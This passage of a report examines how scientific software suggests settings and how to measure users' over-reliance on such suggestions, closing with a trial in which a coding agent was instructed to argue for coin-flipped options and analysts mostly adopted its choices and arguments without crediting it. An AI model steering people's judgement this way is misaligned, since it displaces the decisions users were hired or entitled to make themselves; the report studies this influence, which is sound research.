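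The default has an average loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, compared with 4 for forced choice. So the default is better, even though it fails badly on one data set in ten.

Now add a check that inspects the data before the run. It catches 70% of the unusual data sets, but also wrongly stops 10% of the ordinary ones. Whenever it stops a run, it asks the user for a value. For 100 data sets, the costs are:

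| Data sets | What happens | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 ordinary | The check lets them through and the default applies | 1 | 81 |
| 9 ordinary | False alarm, so the user chooses | 4 | 36 |
| 7 unusual | The check catches them and the user chooses | 4 | 28 |
| 3 unusual | The check misses them and the default applies | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | | | 205 |

The average is 2.05, which beats both alternatives. The check still leaves 60 of the 205 points in the three cases it misses.

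The ranking depends on how common unusual data are. If they make up less than about 2.6% of the total, the false alarms do more harm than the check prevents, and the plain default is best. Above 36%, it is better to ask everyone. The ranking also depends on the user's skill. Forced choice is best if the loss from a novice's choice is below about 1.7, and the plain default is best if that loss is above about 9.3.

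The result can also reverse if errors are visible in the output. Suppose users notice when the default has failed and rerun the analysis, so that a failure counts as a loss of 5 instead of 20. The average loss is then 1.4 with the default and 1.6 with the check, so the default does better. Checks are most useful for parameters whose errors users wouldn't notice in the output.

The example makes two generous assumptions about users. The first is that novices do as well on unusual data as on ordinary data, although unusual data are probably harder. If their choices lead to a loss of 3 on ordinary data and 13 on unusual data, forced choice still averages 4, but the check now averages 2.59, because novices have to choose in more of the cases they handle worst. The second is that people respond to a warning by choosing a value. If half of them dismiss it and keep the default, the average rises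 to about 2.48, even if novices do equally well on both kinds of data. They would have some reason to dismiss it, since 9 of the 16 warnings are false alarms.

A smart default can do better than the check without asking anyone. If a rule gets half of the unusual data sets right and keeps the same setting for the ordinary ones, the average falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. To get real numbers, a developer could run the program on varied data sets with known answers, once with the default and once with values chosen by novices.

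### A rule based on the data

The simplest way to compute a suggestion is with a formula that uses a few facts about the data. For example, Belkina and colleagues propose setting t-SNE's learning rate to the number of data points divided by the exaggeration factor, which is normally 12. For a million cells, this gives about 83,000.

The rule has some theoretical support. Other researchers had proved that a simpler version of t-SNE, with a fixed step size, will generally not settle on a map if the learning rate times the exaggeration factor exceeds the number of points, and the rule sets the rate exactly at that limit. Belkina and colleagues also tried rates from 25 to about two million on one data set. The maps improved up to about 64,000, and the method had become unstable by 256,000.

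They combined the formula with a second rule, which ends the exaggeration phase based on how quickly the map is improving. Together, the two rules at least halved the computing time compared with the standard settings on the same software. The maps also matched the original data more closely than those made with the standard settings, even when the standard settings ran for 20,000 steps. With 20 million blood cells, the new settings separated the known cell types in 770 steps, while the standard settings showed no clear structure after 4,000.

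These are large gains, although some of the researchers worked for companies whose software includes the method. Others have adopted the learning-rate rule. The *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, a free t-SNE program, gives the same formula as the default and recommends keeping it.

Rules typically fail when they leave out something that matters. Belkina's data sets all had at least a million points, so those tests cannot show whether the formula's rate of 50 for 600 points is a good value. Maxent's rule for feature classes has a similar weakness. According to *Meta-Analysis and MaxEnt Model Prediction of the Distribution of Phenacoccus solenopsis Tinsley*, the program always uses straight lines. It adds parabolas when there are more than 10 records, hinges when there are more than 15, and both steps and interactions between variables when there are more than 80. An ecologist who adds an 81st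 sloth record therefore gets a different kind of model. The rule also ignores where the records come from, so it treats 81 records from one roadside the same as 81 from across the continent.

### A search over settings

A program can try many values and keep the one that scores highest, instead of predicting the best value. ENMeval, an R package, does this for Maxent. The user supplies the species records, the environmental maps and a list of settings to try. ENMeval fits a model for each combination of settings, tests it on records held back from the fitting, and returns a table of scores.

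*Evidence of ecological niche shift in Rhododendron ponticum (L.) in Britain* shows a typical ENMeval run. The researchers combined six sets of feature classes with eight multipliers from 0.5 to 4 to make 48 models. ENMeval divided the records into four regions and tested each model on a region that had not been used to fit it. This is a harder test than holding back records at random, because a randomly chosen record often has a close neighbour among the records used for fitting.

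Searches like this suggest that no single multiplier could replace Maxent's default of 1. According to *MaxEnt model-based prediction of potential suitable habitats of three Trichosanthes L. species*, earlier studies often found the best values between 2 and 4. *Catchment prioritization for freshwater mussel conservation in the Northeastern United States* tested values from 1 to 15 and chose multipliers from 1 to 7, depending on the species. A search that starts at 1 would miss the 0.4 that suited one of the fungi. When the best value is at the edge of the range, as it was for at least one mussel, the program should widen the search before suggesting one.

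A search also needs a score, and choosing one is often a judgement call. On Liao's 60 points, the choice of score changed the best perplexity from about 9 to 45. An interface that offers to "optimise" the setting still has to ask what the map is for, or the developer will be making that choice for the user. Liao and colleagues suggest showing the settings for which no alternative improves one score without making another worse, so that the user can pick from a short list.

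Some scores are a poor basis for choosing settings. *The Response of Krascheninnikovia ceratoides (L.) Gueldenst. to Environmental Changes*, a study of a shrub in the Kunlun Mountains, compared different numbers of background points, which Maxent uses to sample the landscape. The researchers preferred 700 because it gave the best score on the records used to fit the model, but such a score can reward overfitting. In the rhododendron study, ENMeval tested the models on separate regions, but the researchers made the final selection with AICc, which is calculated from the fitting data.

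Even a score on held-back records overstates how well the winning candidate performs. If the default is among the 48 candidates, the best candidate can never score worse than the default, and some of its lead will be due to chance. To measure the gain, researchers need further records that were not used in the search, like the separate samples on which Huang and Boutros tested their random forests.

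A program can shorten a long search by trying only some of the values. Liao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough model of how the score depends on the setting and uses it to choose the next value to try. After 20 trials, it matched an exhaustive search of 60 trials. Each trial averaged ten runs, because t-SNE starts from random positions and gives a slightly different map each time.

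### A model trained on past workflows

Galaxy is a free web platform on which researchers connect tools into workflows, for example to clean DNA sequences, align them to a genome and look for mutations. It has thousands of tools, so newcomers often don't know which one to use next. In *Tool recommender system in Galaxy using deep learning*, Kumar, Rasche and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that takes the series of tools a user has connected so far and returns a ranked list of suggestions for the next one.

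Kumar and colleagues split more than 18,000 workflows from Galaxy's European server into shorter sequences and trained the network to predict the last tool in each. Its top suggestion was correct 98% of the time on sequences it had not seen. *Transformer-based tool recommendation system in Galaxy* (Kumar, Grüning and Backofen, 2023) used about 60,000 workflows and a newer type of network. The newer network's precision was similar overall, and about 85% for the least-used quarter of the tools.

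In the 2021 paper, however, a suggested tool is "correct" if it is compatible with the one before it. In the paper's own example of a compatible but wrong workflow, a researcher rounds decimal measurements of gene activity to whole numbers and passes them to a tool whose statistics are designed for counts. Galaxy runs the workflow without an error, but the results are invalid.

The 2023 system also suggested a tool that was compatible but not a sensible next step. After a tool that predicts the effects of coronavirus mutations, it suggested FreeBayes, which finds mutations. No training workflow contained this sequence, and the researchers count the suggestion as a sign that the network can generalise. But an analyst normally has to find mutations before predicting their effects, so a newcomer who followed the suggestion could do the steps in the wrong order.

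This method typically fails by repeating popular habits. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues gave more weight in training to tools that people had used often over the past year, because they took recent use as a sign of relevance. Tools that nobody had used for a year disappeared from the suggestions. The 2023 version sorts its final list by the past year's use. But the developers also took steps to help rare tools, such as training the network on examples of them as often as on examples of common ones.

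Popularity is a reasonable guide when most people choose well. But a recommender trained on the FSL brain-imaging studies in Yeung's survey would probably have suggested a lax cluster threshold, since most of those studies used one. Suggestions could also reinforce themselves, because people use the tool at the top of the list more, which keeps it there. Training only on workflows that experts have reviewed could limit this, but it would leave far fewer examples.

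### A language model that proposes values

Unlike the other methods, a language model can use the user's own description of what they want. It can combine this with the data, the documentation and a picture of the current result to propose a value, usually with a reason.

*AVA* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, the Autonomous Visualization Agent. It was built with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images. The user states a goal, such as making a structure inside a medical scan visible. The agent checks whether the picture meets the goal, changes a setting and checks again. In some versions the developers wrote rules for changing the setting, while in others the model could choose the change. Liu and colleagues also used the agent to adjust the settings of methods like t-SNE.

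They ran some small tests of whether the model could read such pictures, which they did not intend as a rigorous evaluation. GPT-4V always recognised that a scatter plot contained clusters, but counted them correctly only 60% of the time. In a parallel coordinates plot, which draws each data point as a line across several axes, it counted them correctly 20% of the time. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4V, so these figures are a poor guide to how a model would perform in 2026. The tests also did not check whether the settings it chose were right.

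A better model could still judge a result by its appearance. An agent might accept Belkina's more appealing map as finished, despite its broken cell types. A language model may also suggest a value because it is common in published papers, and most of the papers that reported Maxent's multiplier used the default. The model's explanation can sound convincing even if that is why it chose the value.

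Developers who want a language model to suggest values can test it on data sets with known answers. They should ask it for a value several times for each data set, because its suggestion may vary, and compare the results with those from the fixed default, a simple rule and a search. Weber and colleagues warn that a comparison is unfair if researchers tune one method carefully and leave the others at their defaults. Similarly, a language model that beats an untuned default may still be worse than a formula that is free to run.

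For parameters that depend on the research question, the model may be most useful for explaining the options. It could prompt the ecologist to say whether missing a sloth site is worse than visiting an empty one, and then convert the answer into a cut-off.

### One-click analysis

Majorbio Cloud, a Chinese platform for studying microbes, makes extensive use of presets. Its 26 workflows cover data from DNA to metabolites, and users can start an analysis by selecting it from a menu. The platform presets how to subsample the sequences, how to measure the distance between samples, and which correlation and clustering methods to use. In *Majorbio Cloud 2026 provides comprehensive analysis workflows for microbiome*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that these defaults come from authoritative literature and expert consensus and ensure scientific validity and reproducibility.

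All of the article's authors work for the company that makes the platform, and their evidence is how widely it is used. They count more than 150,000 researchers and 300,000 projects since 2016. They attribute over 5,050 publications to the platform in the abstract and 8,000 in the main text. For the two most popular workflows, they counted papers by searching Google Scholar for the platform's web address together with a technical term.

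These numbers show that many scientists find the platform useful enough to publish with. But a paper counts towards the total whether or not its settings suited the data, so a high total isn't evidence that the presets are right. FSL's lax cluster threshold also did well by this measure. To support the claim of validity, the company could run its defaults on samples made from known mixtures of microbes and compare the results with those of experts who chose their own settings.

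Some of these presets also depend on the research question. For example, one measure of the distance between two samples compares which species are present, while another gives more weight to the common ones. The disappearance of a rare species from a lake strongly affects the first measure but barely changes the second. The platform has a guide that sets up workflows for particular aims, such as finding antibiotic resistance genes. It could handle the distance measure in the same way, with a one-sentence question before the user clicks.

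Zhao and colleagues also say that the guide minimises the learning curve, but they don't report how long people take to learn the platform with or without it. Kumar and colleagues expected their recommender to save researchers time, but they measured its precision instead. The clearest measured gains from computed settings are Belkina's, in computing time and map quality. To measure learning time, a developer could give one group of newcomers the presets and another the full settings panel, then time both groups and compare their results with a known answer. The test should include some data sets for which the preset is wrong, because otherwise a group that never questions it will look more skilled.

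## Measuring whether users rely on suggestions too much

A program can easily log how many of its suggestions users accept. Developers can use this figure to see whether people use the feature, but a high rate isn't evidence of over-reliance, because users should accept good suggestions. Suppose a program makes 100 suggestions and 90 are right. One ecologist checks them all, accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the other 10. A second accepts 90 without checking any, which lets nine errors into the analysis and leaves out nine right suggestions. Both ecologists have an acceptance rate of 90%.

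The second ecologist even meets a widely accepted standard, that people should accept suggestions about as often as the suggestions are right. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that this isn't enough, because people also have to know which suggestions to accept.

A log of accepted suggestions also can't show whether the suggestions changed what users entered. An ecologist who accepts a suggested multiplier of 1.0 may have been about to type 1.0 anyway. Most researchers therefore have people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used this method.

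Asking users how much they rely on a program is a weak substitute for measuring how often they follow its suggestions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised advice moved people closer to the ranking the AI favoured without changing how they rated the AI. However, those whose advice drew on their own context reported feeling more influenced, so a direct question about influence may reveal more than a satisfaction score.

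### Right and wrong advice

The most informative cases are those in which either the user's first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed bad advice (over-reliance) |

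Max Schemmer and colleagues turned these outcomes into two rates, which are used in ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. *Relative AI reliance* is how often users correct a wrong first answer when the AI's advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often users keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. Calculating them requires users' answers before and after the advice, and an answer key.

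Suppose an ecologist gets 30 cases wrong at first, receives correct advice from the program on each, and corrects 24 of them. Relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.80. The ecologist gets ten other cases right at first, receives wrong advice on each, and keeps four of the correct answers. Relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. This ecologist usually accepts correct advice, but also usually abandons a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

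The ecologist gets 28 of the 40 answers right. Accepting every suggestion would have given 30, so deciding case by case made the result slightly worse. If the advice had been wrong in 20 of the 40 cases, the same two shares would have given 24 right answers, compared with 20 for accepting every suggestion. Whether being selective helps therefore depends on how often the program is wrong as well as on the user's skill. The share of 0.40 is also based on only ten cases. If the cases are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69.

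Developers need to report both shares, because a design can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples helped people correct more of their own errors, but people also kept fewer of their right answers. An overall score can hide such details. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

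Neither share covers cases in which the user and the program make the same mistake. If an ecologist and the program both take a cluster of roadside records as a sign of good sloth habitat, the suggestion confirms the error and the ecologist has less reason to look again. An older measure includes these cases because it counts every wrong suggestion that ends in a wrong answer as over-reliance, but it also counts errors that users would have made without the program.

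According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, the most common measure of over-reliance divides the number of wrong suggestions that people accept by the total number of cases. By this measure, a program that makes half as many errors will seem to cause about half as much over-reliance, even if its users are just as uncritical as before.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a certain DNA test requires. Wrong advice overturned 38 right answers in 560 assessments, or about 7%. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must be higher, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the person was wrong at first.

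Right advice corrected only 29 wrong answers, so by this count the AI did more harm than good. But it helped by another measure, the average distance from the true percentage, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when people had plenty of time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. A developer should decide before the test which of these measures matters to users. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 67 changes could be ordinary variation in people's answers from one fortnight to the next.

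### Agreement and influence in four medical experiments

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreeing with an AI differs from being influenced by it. They applied their measures to four experiments, which they say included 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. The clinicians read knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. They gave an answer, saw advice that was right 70% to 80% of the time, and answered again.

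The clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI in 79% of cases, but the clinicians switched to the AI's answer after only 7% of its recommendations. In most of the cases where they agreed, they had already chosen the same answer before seeing any advice.

The *influence index* measures this difference as the agreement between the AI and the final answers minus the agreement between the AI and the first answers, after correcting for agreement expected by chance. For example, if corrected agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.54, the index is 0.14. Campagner and colleagues report that value for all four experiments together. The index was about zero for the knee scans and highest for the X-rays, at 0.27, though the X-ray experiment included only seven orthopaedists, who read 12 images each. The index shows how persuasive the advice is, whether or not it is right.

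Two further measures distinguish following wrong advice from rejecting right advice. The measure of automation bias divides the odds that a user starts with the right answer and then follows wrong advice by the odds that the user starts with the right answer and resists it. A value of 1 means that users follow and resist equally often. If the ecologist above received 100 suggestions in all, the value is (6/94) / (4/96), or about 1.5. The measure of *self-anchoring bias* divides the odds that a user starts with a wrong answer and then rejects right advice by the odds that the user starts with a wrong answer and takes it. For the ecologist, this is (6/94) / (24/76), or about 0.2.

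The clinicians had the opposite problem to the ecologist. Their automation bias was 0.19 and their self-anchoring bias was 2.00, so they usually resisted wrong advice but also rejected right advice more often than they took it. For the radiologists reading knee scans, the figures were 0.02 and 6.94. Campagner and colleagues suggest making those radiologists more aware of what the AI can do. However, the radiologists were right 79% of the time without help and the AI 80%, so they had little reason to defer to it in general. They would have needed a way to tell which of its answers were better than their own.

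*Appropriate influence* compares users' reliance with chance. Campagner and colleagues first work out *R*, the share of recommendations that users handled well. This includes correcting an error after right advice and keeping a right answer against wrong advice. When the user and the AI agreed from the start, the case counts only if the user's confidence moved in the right direction, up if both were right and down if both were wrong. They then estimate *E*, the value of *R* to expect if the user and the AI answered independently and confidence rose or fell at random:

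appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − *R*) / (1 − *E*)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Across the four experiments *R* was 0.51 and the score was −0.05, which implies that *E* was about 0.53.

The rule about confidence is partly responsible for this poor result. A radiologist who is right and already certain cannot become more certain, so agreeing with correct advice adds nothing to the score. That may help explain the −0.59 for the knee scans, where only the low-confidence group scored above zero. Campagner and colleagues also caution that they did not correct for their many comparisons. The switch rate and Schemmer's two shares are easier for a developer of scientific software to interpret.

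### How far users move towards a number

Many suggestions in scientific software are numbers, and users can follow a number part of the way. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final value − first value) / (advice − first value)

Suppose an ecologist first sets Maxent's multiplier to 1.0, the program suggests 3.0, and the ecologist settles on 2.5. The weight is (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, so the ecologist moved three quarters of the way to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

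Earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people move about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues used regression to measure how much weight pathology staff gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44, so the staff treated the two as almost equal.

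The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the user's first value, so researchers have to drop these cases, even though a program that confirms a poor choice may well make the user more confident in it. A small gap between the advice and the first value can also produce an extreme weight. If the first value is 2.9, the advice is 3.0 and the final value is 2.5, the weight is −4, and a few such cases can badly distort an average.

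Users can also overshoot the suggestion. An ecologist who starts at 1.0, receives a suggestion of 3.0 and ends at 3.5 has a weight of 1.25. Another who reacts against the same suggestion and ends at 0.5 has a weight of −0.25. Researchers often replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, which makes the second ecologist look the same as someone who ignored the suggestion.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version that is always between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the user moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. For the ecologist who ended at 2.5, it gives 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), again 0.75. But it doesn't account for direction, so the ecologist who moved away to 0.5 scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.5), or about 0.17, the same as one who moved towards the advice and stopped at 1.33.

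Many scientific parameters range over several orders of magnitude, which complicates the measurement. Suppose a biologist would have set t-SNE's learning rate to 200, the program suggests 83,000, and the biologist settles on 4,000. The weight of advice is below 0.05, which implies that the suggestion hardly mattered, even though the biologist multiplied the rate by 20. On a logarithmic scale, the weight is about 0.50. Developers should use the scale on which equal steps have roughly equal effects on the result.

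None of these versions measures whether users were right to move towards the suggestion. A weight of 0.75 is good if 3.0 was the better value and bad if 1.0 was. Rosbach and colleagues found that people moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less than when it was good. To detect this, researchers need to know the correct answers and calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

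### Spotting flawed suggestions

An interface may ask users to check suggestions and flag the bad ones. Some people who flag few are poor at seeing flaws, while others see them but hesitate to object. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H*, which is the share of flawed suggestions that the user flags, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the share of sound ones that the user flags by mistake. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

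d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

c = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that one half becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. The first result, d′, measures how well the user can tell flawed suggestions from sound ones, and a value of 0 means guessing. The second, c, is the evidence threshold, which is positive when the user needs a lot of evidence before saying yes and negative when a little is enough.

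Suppose a user flags 60% of flawed suggestions and 10% of sound ones. Z(0.60) is about 0.25 and Z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. This user can tell flawed suggestions from sound ones fairly well but is reluctant to object. Someone with the same d′ but c = 0 would flag about 78% of the flawed suggestions and 22% of the sound ones.

If 10 suggestions in 100 are flawed, the lower threshold catches about two more of them and raises about 11 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is at least six times as bad as a false alarm. If the user's threshold is the problem, the developer can make objecting quicker or explain the harm a missed flaw could do. A low d′ requires a different remedy, such as better information on the screen or more training.

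Readers who compare studies need to check what "yes" means in each. Here it means "this suggestion is flawed", so a high threshold lets errors through. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people said yes to accept a proposed answer, so a low threshold risked accepting wrong answers. Recommendations in that experiment lowered people's thresholds but hardly changed their accuracy.

The formulas also fail when a user catches every flaw or never raises a false alarm, because Z(1) and Z(0) are infinite. This happens often with only two or three planted errors per person. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to each of the totals they are divided by.

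### Judgement calls

Most of these measures need an answer key. The switch rate, the influence index and the weight of advice can be calculated without one, but then they can't show over-reliance. Many decisions in scientific software have no answer key. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that measures based on accuracy don't work for evaluative judgements, and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly tested reliance on tasks with a fixed right answer.

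A *randomised lean* measures how much a program influences its users' choices. The researcher picks two defensible options and randomly assigns which one the program favours for each user. For example, Maxent could favour keeping hinge features for half of the ecologists and leaving them out for the other half, with everything else the same. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' choices that is too large to be luck must come from the program's lean.

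Suppose 70% of ecologists keep the hinges when the program favours them, and 40% keep them when it favours leaving them out. The lean made a difference of 30 percentage points. In the first group 70% followed the program, and in the second 60% did, so the follow rate in two groups of equal size is 65%. The same figure comes from a general formula:

follow rate = 1/2 + (difference between groups) / 2

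which here is 0.50 + 0.30/2 = 0.65. If the program had no influence, the difference would be zero and half of the users would still "follow" it by coincidence. A follow rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the program swayed 65% of users. If nobody does the opposite of what the program favours, 40% would have kept the hinges anyway, 30% would have left them out anyway, and the lean decided the matter for the remaining 30%. The AI company Anthropic used this method in a trial with data analysts, which *Everything but the Software* (2026) describes and the next section covers.

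It also helps to include a third group that sees no suggestion. If half of them keep the hinges, suggesting hinges raised the share who kept them by 20 points, and suggesting against hinges lowered it by only 10. With more than two options, fewer people match the suggestion by coincidence, and it is simpler to compare how often people choose an option when the program suggests it and when it doesn't.

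A large difference shows influence, which isn't necessarily over-reliance. Both options are defensible, and a user with no preference loses little by taking the one on offer. A researcher can test whether the same ecologists would have rejected the suggestion after checking it by later showing them both maps, explaining the difference and asking which they would publish. Influence still matters when it affects many people in the same way. If one program nudges every ecologist towards hinges, hinges may be used throughout a whole literature even though few of its authors chose them.

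Researchers who randomly bias suggestions to measure reliance should do so on practice data or with people who have agreed to take part. Otherwise, the bias could end up in somebody's published results.

### A test before release

A developer can combine these methods in one test before releasing a feature that makes suggestions. It needs people like the intended users, data sets with known answers, and a few *seeded errors*, which are wrong suggestions planted on purpose. One group works with the suggestions and another does the same tasks without them. Some time later, both groups analyse a new data set without help. Here is an invented set of results:

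| Share of right answers | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a sound suggestion | 85% | 55% |
| Tasks with a seeded error | 35% | 50% |
| Later task without help | 45% | 55% |

The group with suggestions got 65% of the seeded tasks wrong. The group without suggestions got 50% of them wrong, so the seeded errors account for only 15 of those 65 points. Sound suggestions raised accuracy by 30 points.

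To estimate the effect in ordinary use, the developer has to replace the share of seeded errors with the program's real error rate. If the program is wrong in 5% of real cases, users would get 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 35% = 82.5% right with suggestions and about 55% without them. This calculation leaves out the harm found in the later task, where people who had used the suggestions did 10 points worse when working alone. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers rarely measure such losses of skill, and argue that they should.

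First answers are worth recording because the weight of advice and Schemmer's shares depend on them, but asking for them can change behaviour. According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, having people form their own view first may reduce over-reliance but can also lead to under-reliance. The finished program will show the ecologist a filled-in box without first asking for their own answer. A developer can therefore ask only half of the suggestion group for first answers and check whether the other half accept more of the seeded errors.

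The size of the groups depends on the smallest effect that the developer wants to detect. Suppose users accept 60% of seeded errors in the current interface and the developer hopes that a new one will reduce this to 40%. Each person sees one seeded error. The usual aims are an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of people in each group is then

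*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)²

which is just over 94, so the test needs about 95 people per group. A fall from 60% to 50% would need about 385. With 28 people per group, as many as Rosbach and colleagues had in total, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 35 points.

Showing each person several seeded errors reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of errors, because someone who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, the developer would need about 45 people per group instead of 95. If each person's answers were independent, 24 per group would be enough.

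A red warning beside every suggestion might reduce accepted errors to 40% simply by scaring users away from good and bad suggestions alike. To pass the test, a design must therefore also keep any drop in the acceptance of sound suggestions within a limit the developer sets in advance. This part of the test gets more data, because each person sees many more sound suggestions than flawed ones.

### The limits of seeded errors

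Tests with frequent errors could make users seem more vigilant than they are, because people who find two or three errors in an hour start looking for more. The medical advice in the experiments of Campagner and colleagues was wrong 20% to 30% of the time. A mature program may be wrong once in a hundred runs, and a user who has seen 99 good suggestions is likely to check the next one less carefully. A developer can test this by planting one error late in a long session, after many sound suggestions, but needs larger groups because each participant sees only one error.

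Seeded errors may also be too obvious. Any ecologist who has read the manual would question a multiplier of 50, but the difference between 1 and 3 is easy to miss and can still change the map a great deal. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working AI and its real mistakes, while seven of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. A developer can similarly reuse wrong suggestions from earlier versions of the program. Errors can also be too hard to find. If nothing on the screen or in the data could reveal an error, whether a user accepts it doesn't show how carefully they checked.

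The choice of participants also limits the results. In 20 of the 22 experiments, they were members of the public or other novices, often working on tasks unrelated to anything they knew. An ecologist mapping sloths knows the animal and has a paper that depends on the map being right. Online volunteers are much easier to recruit in groups of 95, but experiments on them can't show whether knowing the animal helps a person notice a bad multiplier.

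Developers can only plant errors they know about. Few developers of brain-imaging software in 2010 would have thought to plant false clusters caused by a lax default threshold, because hardly anyone knew how often the threshold produced them. Eklund and colleagues found that problem by testing the software without users.

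## How far people follow AI suggestions

In the experiment closest to scientific software, 50 professional data analysts each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, October 2026). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic. At five points in the analysis, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

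Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity. The farms had also chosen for themselves whether to join, so a plain comparison could mistake a head start for an effect of the advice. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

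| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms, set against the change in other farms | Level of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
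| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for its side honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other side.

On the first four choices, the analysts ended up choosing the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss that decided which option the agent favoured also decided about 72% of these choices. The other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured.

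This is evidence that the agent influenced analysts, but not that it led them into error. A competent reviewer could have accepted either option in every row of the table, so an analyst who always followed the agent could still have produced a sound report. The cooperative might still have lost something, because it hired an analyst to judge what productivity should mean for its members, and in most cases a coin toss determined the answer.

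KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed. This was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed, so second thoughts alone don't explain the switching.

When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This does not prove that the agent planted ideas in people's heads, as some commentators claimed, because people may repeat an argument simply because it is good, and those asked for reasons usually don't say where the reasons came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues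 leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along, but in either case a written justification is a poor guide to who made the choice.

### The recommendation and the quality of the work

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this effect was not significant either (p = 0.11).

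By then, however, the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each of the four earlier choices could move it by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold of 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent could therefore have influenced the final decision without saying anything about it. The 82% is based on at most 50 recommendations, so it is less certain than the 86%.

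The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration can't completely rule out that they chose their analysis after seeing results. However, a flexible choice of analysis could not explain an effect of 72 points. The late registration would matter more if the researchers had presented the 17-point effect as a finding, but they reported it as non-significant.

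A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. Coding agents normally get no such instruction, so they may argue less hard or mention alternatives more often. But even without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Its own preferences could therefore push most analysts the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed them in different directions.

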